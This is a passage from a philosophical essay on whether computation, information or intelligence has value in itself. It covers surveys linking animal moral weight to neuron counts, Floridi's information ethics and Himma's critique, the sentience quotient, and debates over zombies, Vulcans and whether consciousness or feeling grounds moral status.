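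Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Depending on the species, between 14% and 33% of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought one animal was worth as much as one human, while between 18% and 32% thought no number of animals would be worth as much as one human. The medians correlate very highly with neuron counts in all three surveys, but the correlation stays high if one replaces the medians with the animals' ranks, from 1 to 6. Almost any list that puts these six species in roughly the same order would therefore seem to match their neuron counts. The surveys support only the more modest finding that people tend to value animals with more neurons more highly.

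Few respondents can have known how many neurons a pig has, so they must have relied on something else to compare animals. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, notes that neuron counts roughly follow people's intuitions about how intelligent different species are. If people also take intelligence as a sign of richer feelings, they could rank animals by how much they seem to feel and still end up with something like a ranking by neurons. This would be consistent with saying, as many of them presumably would, that processing power doesn't matter in itself.

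Familiarity might produce a similar ranking. A chimpanzee has a face and hands like ours, but a lobster has no expression we can read. Ladak, Harris and Anthis's finding about human-like bodies suggests that such resemblances matter to people. Chimpanzees and elephants are also the two animals in the table that respondents were least likely to have eaten.

Body size may explain why lobsters did so well in Alexander's survey, where respondents gave a lobster 40 times as much value as its share of neurons would suggest. One of his correspondents pointed out that lobsters have fewer neurons than ants, but that people may assume they are advanced because they are so big. Size can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees weigh far less than elephants and did about as well. But size is hard to separate from neuron numbers, because larger bodies need more neurons for sensing and movement even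 if the animal is no cleverer.

Some respondents may value intelligence for its own sake, which is a less comfortable explanation. The phrase "moral value" is vague, so respondents may have considered whose death would be the greater loss as well as who suffers more. The surveys covered only six species, which differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Asking about a lobster and an ant would help, since the ant has more neurons but the lobster is much bigger.

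### Causes that might discredit the intuition

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that people would have held it whether or not it was true. In an essay on brain size on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses several causes of belief that could support such an argument. He doesn't think there is an objectively right answer about how much brains of different sizes matter, so he presumably counts an influence as a bias if we would want to correct it once we noticed it. Either way, we need to know which judgements the cause affects. Something that makes us care too little about insects may have no effect on what we think about the second rack.

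Convenience is an obvious source of bias. As Tomasik says, life is much harder if we have to worry about mice, minnows and insects, so we have an interest in dismissing them. This would make us care too little about small animals, and it may affect our attitudes to machines too. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues observe in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) that the possible suffering of AI systems tends to get less attention than risks closer to human interests.

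Yet Rethink Priorities' respondents don't seem to have chosen their answers to excuse their habits. A commenter on the article pointed out that the median answer for chickens was 1,000, while the average American eats more than 1,000 chickens in a lifetime. Taken literally, the median answer implies that eating chicken over a lifetime, as the average American does, is as bad as killing a person. Perhaps people are generous in surveys because their answers don't require them to change their behavior.

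The wish to avoid obligations also explains the paired cases poorly. If computing had value in itself, we might have to pay for electricity to keep idle machines doing arithmetic, so we have some motive to deny that it does. But a simulated brain with a toothache would be a much greater burden, since we might have to treat its pain and could no longer erase the brain when we needed the memory. People who only wanted to avoid obligations would have more reason to dismiss the toothache than the arithmetic.

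Fear might also contribute to the reluctance. In Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem more threatening, and Ladak, Harris and Anthis suggest that people may give the most moral consideration only to AIs with good intentions. Fear could therefore make us care too little about very capable machines. But it can't explain our reaction to the second rack, because a machine doing pointless arithmetic isn't threatening.

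Our poor sense of large numbers is a more serious problem. Most people can picture three cows but not three million, and their concern usually grows far more slowly than the number. Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave answers as high as 10⁴⁶ animals to one human. That many lobsters would have more mass than the Milky Way, so these respondents probably meant "never" rather than an exchange rate. Insensitivity to numbers makes us undervalue large totals of small things, which could distort our judgements about insects and about whether 12 billion forecasters could outweigh a toothache.

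Our poor sense of large numbers has less influence on the paired cases, because we can make the numbers smaller. Suppose a pocket calculator multiplies 7 by 8 while nobody is looking. There is no large number to misjudge, and the multiplication still doesn't seem to make anything better. It might have a value too tiny for us to notice, but our poor sense of large numbers gives us no reason to think so.

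We also find it hard to empathise with unfamiliar things. According to the review *Robots As Intentional Agents*, people feel less guilty about harming agents that don't seem to have minds. Perceiving a mind in someone makes people more generous and honest, and the effect is stronger if that person resembles them or belongs to their group. Tomasik mentions drone operators who call civilian casualties "bug splats" because people look as small as insects from the air. This bias leads us to care too little about things that are small, distant or strange, and perhaps too much about machines with human faces.

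Most of this bias should cancel out in the paired cases, because the same simulated brain is there whether or not the second rack is running, and the woman who sees the teapot is a human being whichever algorithm her brain uses. A subtler difficulty is that to empathise with something, we have to imagine being in its position, and we can't do this with a thing that has no point of view. We would therefore feel no empathy for the second rack even if its work were valuable, so our lack of empathy isn't evidence that the work has no value.

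This objection does apply to the paired cases. If empathy were our only way of recognising value, our indifference to pointless arithmetic would be no evidence that it lacks value. But many people value ancient forests and paintings for their own sake without imagining being one. They could value the arithmetic in the same way, but hardly anyone seems to.

What Tomasik calls dualist confusion pushes in the opposite direction from most of these biases. Dualists think the mind is something in addition to the physical world. If consciousness is an invisible extra that a brain either has or lacks, people naturally assume that all conscious brains have it equally. Tomasik thinks this assumption is almost impossible to defend once we regard consciousness as a collection of computations, because brains differ so much in size and complexity. He thinks the confusion makes us give small brains too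 much weight compared with large ones. This mistake is about how much conscious beings count, so it wouldn't by itself make us deny value to a machine that feels nothing.

Dualist habits of thought could still influence judgments about the paired cases. Someone who pictures experience as a separate ingredient can easily imagine removing it from a machine while leaving all the computing in place. If experience is a kind of computation, she may sometimes be imagining something impossible. But this problem doesn't affect every case, because a computationalist can believe that the forecaster feels nothing since it runs the wrong sort of program, and can be as indifferent to its calculations as a dualist is. Tomasik, who is not a dualist, thinks that swapping an unconscious algorithm in the brain makes no difference to the person.

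## Views on which information or intelligence has value of its own

People have often felt sure that slaves, foreigners or animals didn't count for their own sake, and our indifference to the second rack of processors could be a similar mistake. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* that moral concern should extend much further than it usually does. He thinks everything that exists is an information object and therefore has at least a little intrinsic value, whether or not it is alive or can feel.

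### Pawns, people and levels of abstraction

The idea of an information object comes from object-oriented programming, in which programmers package data together with the operations that act on it. Before that, they thought of a program mainly as a procedure that takes in data and puts out more data. Floridi's example is a pawn in chess. Its data are its colour and position on the board, and its behaviour consists of a few rules about moving forward, capturing diagonally and turning into another piece at the far side. Players can replace a missing wooden pawn with a cork because, for the purposes of the game, the real pawn is the package of data and rules.

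We can describe anything in this way if we choose the right level of abstraction, which is roughly the set of features we pay attention to. A woman called Mary is a particular person, but she is also a human being, an animal, a living thing and a physical body. Each description leaves out some features of the one before, so it applies to more things. At the most abstract level, Mary is a package of data and behaviour, and so is a customer's profile in a database. Floridi does not claim that she is only that. He asks how many of her features she could lose before she no longer deserved any respect for her own sake.

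Kant held that only free and rational beings have value of their own. Floridi tests this view with the case of Mary, who has been irreversibly brain-dead since birth. A Kantian could say that she has no moral claim on us, but then there would be nothing questionable about taking her organs. The Kantian could say instead that Mary might have been free, but it is also logically possible that a chicken might have been free. Appealing to Mary's potential for freedom doesn't help much, because potential can disappear. A healthy man could become a marathon runner, but not if he loses his legs. At most, a Kantian can say that Mary would have deserved respect if things had gone normally, which doesn't explain why she deserves any now.

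Floridi's solution uses another idea from programming, inheritance, in which a specific class of objects inherits features from the more general classes above it. Freedom belongs to Mary as a person, but she inherits the capacity for pleasure and pain from the wider class of animals. If she has lost her freedom, we can still respect her for what she inherits. If she dies, her corpse still deserves some respect, just as Apollo complains in the *Iliad* that Achilles has no right to abuse Hector's body. According to Floridi, being an information object is what a corpse has in common with everything else that might deserve respect, so this must be the minimum condition for having value.

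One step here is doubtful. A baby who has been brain-dead since birth can't feel pleasure or pain, so that capacity can't be what earns her respect. Mary's case therefore goes almost directly from a free agent to a corpse. It still raises a good question, because most people think it would be wrong to put her body out with the rubbish.

### Why stop at living things?

Another of Floridi's arguments doesn't depend on Mary. Anyone who extends moral concern from people to animals and then to plants has to explain why it should stop there. The philosopher Paul Taylor limited it to living things because things can go well or badly for them, which gives each a good of its own. Floridi replies that benefit and harm are just the biological forms of enhancement and damage, and that inanimate things can be damaged too. By Taylor's standard, the two giant Buddhas of Bamiyan had no intrinsic value, and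 God would have none either, if God exists and cannot be harmed. Some people already seem to care about lifeless things in this way, such as the geologists who have a code of conduct against painting bright numbers on rock faces.

Floridi also offers a thought experiment much like Moore's isolation test. Suppose two worlds are exactly alike except that in one, somebody has destroyed a unique database. Floridi thinks the world with the database is better, though perhaps only very slightly. He calls the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects "information entropy", which is different from entropy in physics. He holds that we should prevent it where we can, but that other moral considerations can override this duty, and that it would be silly to call deleting an old copy a crime.

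In *Do we have moral duties towards information objects?*, Brey finds these arguments unconvincing. He objects, among other things, that the theory puts a human being on the same level as a vat of toxic waste, since both are information objects. In *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) replies that everything can have some value without having equal value, just as all physical things take up space without being the same size.

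That reply seems right, but another of Floridi's replies is weaker. Brey says we need good reasons to start valuing things for their own sake. Floridi replies that we should presume things have value until we learn otherwise. He says we need a reason to start hating something, but not to start loving it. This is plausible when loving something uses no resources. But storing a database takes electricity and space that people could use for something else, so it is fair to ask for a reason before we keep one for its own sake.

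### Himma's objections

The philosopher Kenneth Himma criticised the theory in detail in *There's something about Mary* (2004). He points out that people use "intrinsic value" in two senses. They may mean that rational people typically want a thing for its own sake, or that we owe the thing respect and could wrong it. Pleasure has intrinsic value only in the first sense, because spoiling someone's pleasure can wrong the person but not the pleasure.

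People can easily confuse valuing information for its own sake with having moral obligations to it. They do seem to value some knowledge for its own sake. For example, mathematicians wanted to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, although nobody expected the answer to solve a practical problem. As Himma says, it doesn't follow that we owe anything to the theorem, let alone to every rock that some set of truths describes.

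The mathematicians' view gives little support to the capacity thesis. If a proof is valuable for its own sake, its value doesn't depend on how many steps a machine took to find it. The capacity thesis is not a claim that we owe computers anything.

Himma's next objection starts from his view that an information object is a set of propositions describing a thing. Such a set is abstract, like a number, and has no location. Mary has a location and a weight, so she can't be identical with the set that describes her, and respect for one needn't be respect for the other. If Mary had grown up and left instructions for her burial, and somebody threw her body into a river instead, that would be disrespectful to Mary but wouldn't affect the propositions.

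Nobody could damage an information object of this kind. If someone smashes the disk that holds the only copy of a database, people can no longer read the database, but its propositions are no more affected than the number 2 is when a textbook burns. A duty not to destroy information objects would therefore be impossible to violate. It would also be absurdly broad. Himma imagines a woman who died childless but might have had a son. There is a set of propositions about this possible son too, so he would deserve respect even though he never existed.

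Mary's case may not support the theory anyway. People usually treat a stillborn baby with more ceremony than a miscarried fetus, and either with more respect than a rock. But all three are information objects in the same sense, so Himma argues that something else must explain the difference. We may respect corpses because of the people they once were, or for the sake of their families. Himma also reports that those of his students who think death is the end of a person often decide on reflection that we owe the dead nothing. Anyone who can't believe that we owe respect to nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage could reasonably give up the intuition about Mary rather than accept the theory.

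Floridi has an answer to the charge that information objects are only descriptions, though he gave it to a different critic, Bernd Carsten Stahl. He says that an informational entity is not a description of something else. Biologists who treat us as animals pick out something we really are, without implying that we are nothing more, and he thinks the same is true when we treat ourselves as informational organisms. On this reading, Mary is an information object, and whoever damages her body damages that object.

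This removes the gap between Mary and her information object, but the word "information" then adds less to the claim. If everything that exists is informational, having value as an information object is very close to having value because one exists. Floridi is happy with this result and compares his view with those of Plato and Spinoza, who thought that goodness and being are closely connected. Readers who don't already think mere existence is good have only the examples as a reason to accept the view, and the examples have other explanations. The loss of the Buddhas of Bamiyan, for instance, could seem bad because the statues were beautiful and about fifteen centuries old, and because many people mourned them.

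### Existing and computing

If Floridi is right, the argument against the capacity thesis needs a small change. Its second premise was that nothing in a system like the forecaster is good or bad for its own sake, but on his view the forecaster has a little value because it exists. The idle machine and a brick have some value for the same reason. The question is then whether running the forecaster adds to the value it already has as an object, and nothing in Floridi's theory suggests that a machine is worth more for being faster or busier.

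Floridi warns readers not to confuse information objects with the quantitative notions of information in information theory and the theory of computation. In *Understanding Information Ethics* (2009), a later set of replies, he describes his concept as one of relational patterns and contrasts it with Claude Shannon's, which measures information in bits. A pattern can exist without anyone processing it, so the unique database would have the same worth on an unused disk as on a machine that searched it a million times a second.

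Floridi's principles might even count against some computing. The second rack of processors overwrites each product with the next one. If every product is briefly an information object, the rack destroys almost as many of them as it creates, and it might be better to switch it off and keep the last number. Floridi would probably dismiss this concern, as he would concern for an old copy of a database. Still, his theory is about preserving and enriching what exists, which is a different aim from processing information. A computer that fills an archive with new discoveries would serve Floridi's aim, but only as a means.

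### The sentience quotient

A measure that Robert Freitas proposed in 1984 seems closer to the capacity thesis, because it is explicitly about processing. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the formula for what Freitas called the sentience quotient:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

Here I is the rate at which a brain processes information, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional point means ten times as much processing per kilogram.

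Suppose the forecaster processes 10¹⁵ bits per second and has a mass of 100 kilograms. Then I / M is 10¹³, and the forecaster scores 13. If we connect a second forecaster to it, the pair processes 2 × 10¹⁵ bits per second and has a mass of 200 kilograms. I / M is still 10¹³, so the pair also scores 13. The same goes for any number of copies, because n cancels out:

log₁₀(nI / nM) = log₁₀(I / M)

The quotient therefore measures how much information a system processes relative to its mass, not the total amount. If 90 of the forecaster's 100 kilograms are a steel case, removing the case raises the score from 13 to 14 without changing any calculation. A chip that weighs a milligram and processes 10⁹ bits per second scores 15, two points more than the forecaster with its case, although it processes only a millionth as much information.

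This would be a very strange measure of moral importance. Moving the simulated brain with the toothache to lighter hardware would raise its score without making the pain any better or worse. A city of a million people would score about the same as one of its inhabitants, because its mass and processing rate would both be about a million times greater. Multiplying the mass by 10 to the power of the score gives an amount, but that amount is just I, the total processing rate. Someone who thought this total was what mattered would be asserting the capacity thesis, and the quotient is no reason to accept it.

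Freitas doesn't seem to have meant the quotient as a theory of value. He introduced it in a magazine article about the psychology of extraterrestrials, to put very different kinds of minds on a single scale. Tomasik lists it among "information-based definitions of consciousness and moral value", but the formula has no moral content. A high score might be a sign of intelligence, or perhaps of sentience, as the name suggests, but we would need a further argument to show that either follows from dense processing.

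Tomasik's own view resembles the capacity thesis, but he bases moral concern on sentience. He argues that sentience comes in degrees, which depend on the number and complexity of the mental operations relevant to a being's wellbeing. He concludes that even simple programs that learn from reward and punishment deserve a very small amount of moral concern, because he thinks they may be slightly sentient. He says he shares with Freitas and Floridi the sense that moral value comes in gradations based on complexity, but he holds that our obligations are about the wellbeing of individuals. For example, he thinks a minnow may well matter more in itself than an old redwood tree.

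### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. Its supporters often celebrate the growth of intelligence, but they give several different reasons for wanting more of it, so their enthusiasm does not necessarily support the capacity thesis.

One reason to value intelligence is that it helps people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen describes intelligence as the engine of progress and warns that slowing AI down will cause deaths. This reason makes intelligence valuable as a means. If two futures were equally healthy, rich and happy, but one had a thousand times as many processors, it would give us no grounds for preferring that one.

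The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who helped to found effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the name Beff Jezos, makes a more radical case. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), written with another pseudonymous author, describes a tendency in physics towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, and urges us to go along with it. Verdon and his co-author have no special loyalty to biological life. They could be read as valuing growth for its own sake, which would bring them close to the capacity thesis.

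But they also write that civilisations turn energy into utility, and they mention consciousness and intelligence almost as if they were the same thing. If they expect future machines to be conscious, they may be looking forward to the experiences those machines will have. We could test this by asking them to imagine a galaxy full of brilliant machines that feel nothing and help no one. If that galaxy would disappoint them, they don't value intelligence only for itself. Being delighted by it would suggest that they value intelligence, or perhaps energy use, for its own sake, but they would still need an argument for that view. A physical tendency isn't enough to justify it, since water tends to run downhill and nobody thinks valleys are better places for it than mountain lakes.

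### Adaptive systems

Perhaps what matters is the way a system handles information and not how fast it does so. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes on this basis. Systems in Class I simply react. A thermostat that switches between two settings has no memory of earlier inputs, and the output of a Rube Goldberg machine, however elaborate, follows from its input by fixed and reversible steps. Systems in Class II have internal states that record something about the past, but the rule by which they respond never changes. In Class III, the rule changes too. If Tₜ is the rule at time t, Iₜ the input and Rₜ the response, then, apart from random noise,

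Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

The second equation means that each response helps to determine the rule for the next one.

To illustrate the classes, the researchers simulated a thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. They fed each one a regularly alternating signal and plotted output against input. The thermostat's points fell on two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, which indicates memory. The other memristor adjusted its own sensitivity, and its loop gradually drifted as its rule changed.

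Kagan and colleagues propose that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, though belonging to it isn't enough. They also say that minimal agency doesn't necessarily confer moral status. In their view, only conscious agency would, although some philosophers think that agency or desire can matter without consciousness.

The classes don't correspond to computing power either. The adaptive memristor is a single component governed by a few equations, and it belongs to the highest class. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather by fixed rules would belong to a lower one, however many calculations it performed. So even if adaptive systems had moral status, we couldn't infer that faster machines had more of it.

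### What a defender of the capacity thesis would have to show

None of these views includes an example in which two worlds differ only in the amount of computing and the one with more is better. Floridi's two worlds also differ in whether a unique database exists, and a world where someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem contains knowledge that the earlier world lacked. To show that computing is valuable in itself, a defender would have to hold fixed what exists, what is known and what is experienced, and still persuade us that the extra operations were good.

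She would also have to say what she is counting, because the forecaster ranks above the milligram chip in number of operations but below it in operations per kilogram. She would still need a reason to think that the value is positive rather than negative.

The view that computing is good in itself most lacks an explanation of why it would be good. We can say what is bad about a toothache by describing how it feels, and someone who thinks the Buddhas of Bamiyan had value of their own can describe their beauty or their age. A defender of computing's value would have to identify something about a machine multiplying 7 by 8, apart from anything this causes or constitutes, that gives us a reason to be glad it happened.

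## Why experience is thought to matter, and whether it is all that matters

Someone with a toothache has an obvious reason to think that experience matters. But the experience-only thesis also implies that nothing else about a thinking being would matter without experience. Philosophers often test this idea by imagining a being that lacks only experience.

### Zombies

A philosophical zombie behaves and processes information exactly as a human being does, but has no conscious experience. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel pictures his own zombie double going to its office, preparing its classes and submitting papers to journals. He thinks its life might be useful or even inspiring to its colleagues, but that nothing in it could be good or bad for the zombie itself.

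Kriegel imagines that God tells you that you will become a zombie in 24 hours. As compensation, the zombie will live for 900 years, own a magnificent art collection and write a book that transforms philosophy. If you care only about your own good, this is unlikely to console you. Then the devil threatens to destroy the zombie later and replace it with a perfect replica unless you do him a favour. Kriegel predicts that you will not care, and he thinks it would be foolish to spend your last conscious hours trying to prevent the swap.

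When we hope that our own lives will go well, we don't mean it in the sense that a flower does well in the sun. In that sense, a zombie who exercises does better than one who smokes and doesn't exercise, but a corkscrew also does badly if it rusts.

The zombie is a better test than the weather forecaster, which lacks goals, friends and knowledge as well as experience. Our indifference to the forecaster could come from any of these gaps. The zombie does all the computing that a person does, so if its life is worth nothing to it, the computing alone can't be what makes our lives worth something to us. (A computationalist will say that such a being is impossible, but she can still ask what would matter if she were wrong.)

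The intuition is about welfare, or how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Something can be good without being good for anyone. Kriegel allows that a zombie's plays and philosophical books might have immense value, but he would regard accepting God's offer for their sake as a sacrifice. The zombie case therefore supports only part of the experience-only thesis. It suggests that unfeeling computation can't benefit the one who does it, but leaves open whether the results could be valuable.

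### Explaining the intuition

The simplest explanation is hedonism, on which only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse for the one who lives it. A zombie has no such experiences, so nothing benefits or harms it. But Kriegel finds some of hedonism's implications hard to accept. If Sisyphus grinned as he pushed his rock, felt just as fulfilled as Shakespeare did writing his plays, and also had one extra second of tasting a wonderful strawberry, a hedonist would have to say that Sisyphus had the better life. Hedonism also implies that if the rest of your life will be very slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, and God offers to turn you into a zombie now, you should accept, but Kriegel would decline.

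We could avoid the second problem by counting other experiences as good too, such as the experience of understanding something. A mildly unpleasant life might then be worth living because it is interesting. But a very long life of neutral experiences could then outweigh any amount of joy. If each year of emotionless thought adds a value v, however small, and 900 years of bliss are worth B, an endless emotionless life is worth more than the bliss after B/v years. Few of us would choose the emotionless life. Its total value might level off over time, but we would need a reason to think so, and boredom can't be the reason because a being without feelings is never bored.

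Something besides experience also seems to matter. Kriegel describes two emotionless physicists in different worlds who reach the same theory of everything from the same evidence, but the theory is true in only one of the worlds. Their experiences are identical, yet he thinks the physicist who was right has had the better life, and it is the life both were trying to have.

Moore's organic unities, wholes whose value can differ from the sum of their parts' values, might explain how truth and achievement can count for us and not for zombies. In invented units of welfare, Shakespeare's enjoyment of writing *Troilus and Cressida* is worth 10 to him, the play by itself is worth 0, and the two together are worth 18. A salesman who takes equal pleasure in composing spam gets only 10. Kriegel asks where Shakespeare's other 8 units come from. They can't come from the relation between the enjoyment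 and its object, since the salesman's pleasure is related to his spam in the same way. Only the objects differ, and on this theory the play's own value to Shakespeare is still 0.

Kriegel prefers a view on which the play's value for Shakespeare rises from 0 to 8 when he enjoys writing it. The values then add up in the ordinary way, and a zombie who wrote the same play would still get nothing. The philosopher Gwen Bradford has raised a difficulty for this view too. Since enjoying the play adds something that enjoying the spam does not, the play must already have had something special about it. Why, then, wouldn't having written it make even a zombie's life a little better? Kriegel says experience "unlocks" the play's value, but he admits he can't explain how.

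Another proposal is that only conscious beings can have any welfare at all. This explains a distinction that the other views tend to blur: someone whose good and bad experiences cancel out exactly has zero welfare, while a zombie has no welfare level at all, just as a student who never sat an exam has no score. But the proposal needs a theory of welfare to support it, because which beings can have welfare presumably depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, anything with wants can have it, conscious or not.

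Finally, we could reject the intuition and say that a zombie's life can go well. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested to Kriegel that the offer would be more tempting if the zombie's plays made Shakespeare look superficial. Bradford told Kriegel that she would much rather become a zombie that finished her projects than die. He replies that a colleague or a benevolent God could finish them equally well, so she values the finished work, not the zombie's life. He can't fathom why anyone would take the offer for her own sake, but he concedes that someone with a different theory of welfare could do so without contradicting herself.

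His preferred view is weaker than the experience-only thesis. It makes experience necessary for anything to be good for someone, but not the only thing that is good for them. If two mathematicians enjoy their proofs equally and only one proof is valid, the reasoning that made it valid has improved that mathematician's life in a way she can't feel.

### Whether consciousness is good in itself

If a mildly unpleasant life is better than no experience at all, perhaps consciousness is good in itself. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything in experience that makes life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". Lee instead defends the neutral view, that consciousness in itself is neither good nor bad.

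Lee thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from offers like God's. Losing consciousness would mean losing love, music and every other good experience, so we would be dismayed even if consciousness itself were neutral. To test whether consciousness is valuable in itself, we need a case without those good experiences. Lee asks us to consider a patient who can be awake or unconscious during a root canal. Few people would say that it is better for her to be awake. Someone who thinks that consciousness has a lot of value in itself must say that being awake would be better if the pain were mild enough. Lee finds this hard to believe, however mild the pain.

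This needn't conflict with declining God's offer. A slightly unpleasant life still contains friends, memories and interesting work. Lee himself allows that a terminally ill patient in permanent pain may be better off conscious, because she can remember her past and talk to people. The root canal patient has none of these compensations. We can't remove every particular feature of an experience and see whether the remaining consciousness is good, because consciousness is always of something in particular.

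Lee thinks the most attractive rival to his view is that the value of consciousness grows with its quantity, so that a fly's consciousness has a little value and a human's has much more. This would require a way to measure consciousness. We might count the simplest experiences that make up a person's total experience, or the ways her experience can vary, but there is no agreement that either method works. Even if one did, more computing would be valuable only if it brought more consciousness.

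On Lee's own view, consciousness makes value possible without being valuable, much as a stage makes both good and bad performances possible. Pleasures are good and pains are bad because of what those particular experiences are like.

### Vulcans

Chalmers is sympathetic to what he calls consciousness sentientism, the view that a being has moral status if and only if it is capable of experience, whether or not the experience has valence, meaning that it feels good or bad. He uses the term affective sentientism for the view that valence is what matters and that a being without it has no moral status. He thinks this second view is almost obviously false.

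Chalmers's main example is the philosophical Vulcan, a more extreme version of the unemotional Vulcans in *Star Trek*. Philosophical Vulcans consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They can still have goals. A Vulcan might work on a vaccine because she judges that preventing disease is important, although success will bring her no satisfaction. No known human is like this. The closest case he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel physical pain. She experiences little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

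Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive, and that you shouldn't kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. He wouldn't want to become a Vulcan, since their experience is so much poorer than ours, but a life can matter morally even if we wouldn't choose it.

Chalmers supports this judgement with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it is strange that the tiny step from faint feelings to none should make a huge moral difference. If they matter less because their feelings are fainter, then real people with muted emotions matter less than excitable people, which he also finds monstrous.

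A defender of valence could reply that the last step matters most. Someone with faint feelings can still be made slightly happier or unhappier, but a Vulcan can't. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who doubts that a Vulcan has something at stake.

The philosopher Declan Smithies holds that desiring something involves feeling, so that Vulcans have no real desires. Chalmers replies that we do many mundane things without any pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's system for wanting from its system for liking. Smithies also appeals to the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds. Radioman doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy the music. He is just disposed to turn radios on, and it is hard to see what reason he has. Smithies thinks that without feelings we would have no good reasons for our actions either. But a Vulcan isn't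 much like Radioman, because she can explain why a vaccine is worth making, and her reasons seem as good as ours.

Smithies describes a blob on the ocean floor that only has occasional experiences of brightness, a more awkward case for consciousness sentientism to handle. If all conscious beings have moral status, so does the blob. Chalmers is unsure, but somewhat inclined to grant it partial status. If he had to exclude it, he would require conscious feeling, thought or action for moral status, and the Vulcans would still qualify. He is attracted to the view that any experience gives a being partial status and conscious thought gives it full status.

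Lee and Chalmers therefore disagree less than they might appear to. Consciousness could be necessary for moral status even if it has no intrinsic value. But Lee points out that if moral status requires some evaluatively significant properties, consciousness alone might not be enough. On that view, the blob would have no moral status, and the Vulcan could qualify only through her thoughts and projects.

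The disagreement about valence could matter in practice. Chalmers thinks AI systems might have conscious perception or thought before they have feelings. If valence is necessary for moral status, engineers could avoid harming their machines by building them without feelings, but this precaution would fail if Chalmers is right about the Vulcans.

### From Vulcans back to zombies

The Vulcan case was meant to show that consciousness matters even without valence, but it may also be evidence that a being can matter without consciousness, a point the philosopher Joshua Shepherd has pressed. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, notes that Shepherd, who has written a book on the value of consciousness, has become more sympathetic to this idea.

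We need to explain what makes a Vulcan's life important. Her neutral experiences alone don't seem to be enough. The blob's flash of brightness seems worthless, and so does the feeling of a slight breeze on one's arm. It isn't clear why many worthless experiences should add up to something valuable. It is also hard to see what interests a mind would have if it experienced vivid images but wanted nothing and did nothing.

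The Vulcan also understands that some things are worth doing, and she organises her life around them. But a zombie can apparently know that a sacrifice was noble or that a friend needs help, and plan accordingly. If the Vulcan has moral status because of her knowledge of what is valuable or because of her agency, the zombie has a claim to it too. Shepherd doesn't think this settles the matter, but it does make it harder to defend including Vulcans while excluding zombies.

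Someone who thinks that only valence matters can reject the argument's first step by denying that Vulcans have moral status. If a being has no feelings about whether its projects succeed, perhaps it has nothing at stake in them. But they must then accept that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive does not wrong her.

Chalmers replies differently. His intuition is that a conscious being's goals matter even if they involve no feeling, but he doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie's goals. He suggests that consciousness "enables" the value of friendship, knowledge and the satisfaction of desires, because things are meaningful only to conscious beings. This is close to Kriegel's idea of unlocking, and it also leaves open how consciousness does this. One possible explanation, which Chalmers calls speculative, is that consciousness acquaints us directly with at least some things, and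 that things have to be present to us in this way before they can be valuable to us.

If a runaway trolley must hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he is fairly confident that we should save the human. If it must hit either one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies, he is unsure what to think, but in practice he would save the planet. That choice could reflect caution rather than a belief that zombies matter. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens do. The expected importance of 1,000 zombies then equals that of one chicken, and a planet would contain far more than 1,000. So we can be nearly certain that zombies don't matter and still have good reason to save billions of them.

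### Levy's doubts

Levy thinks philosophers have exaggerated the importance of experience. He reports that his own experiences, apart from pain, seem rather faint, and that when a John Coltrane solo uplifts him, the feeling of hearing it doesn't seem to be the reason. He wonders, not quite seriously, whether this means he matters less than a kitten.

Levy's more serious worry is about the view, held by some philosophers, that consciousness makes a being inviolable, so that we may not sacrifice it for the benefit of others. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so on this view it would be wrong to set traps around a grain store, even if only a few mice would die and many people depended on the grain. Giving greater protection to beings with richer experience may not solve this problem, because a mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light receptor in its eyes, compared with our 3, and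 for all we know its visual experience is richer than ours. Levy concludes that if people count for more than mice and shrimps, the explanation is probably something about their minds other than consciousness.

Levy thinks much of the value of consciousness could lie in what philosophers call access consciousness. Information is access conscious if it is available throughout a mind for use in reasoning, speech and action, whether or not having it feels like anything. Some philosophers base our dignity on the privacy of experience, since nobody can have another person's experiences. Levy replies that his thoughts about giraffes are just as private until he tells someone about them, even if thinking them feels like nothing.

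Levy also imagines a man called Donald whose experience switches on and off while the rest of his mind works normally. Donald makes several racist remarks and stands by all of them. It would be absurd to hold him responsible only for those he made while his experience was switched on, so Levy concludes that endorsing a remark doesn't depend on experience.

The example is convincing about responsibility, but it may not show much about moral status. Donald is conscious some of the time, so someone who thinks moral status depends on experience can treat him like a person in dreamless sleep, who keeps her status while she experiences nothing. To test that view, we would need a Donald who had never felt anything, and people would presumably disagree about him just as they do about zombies.

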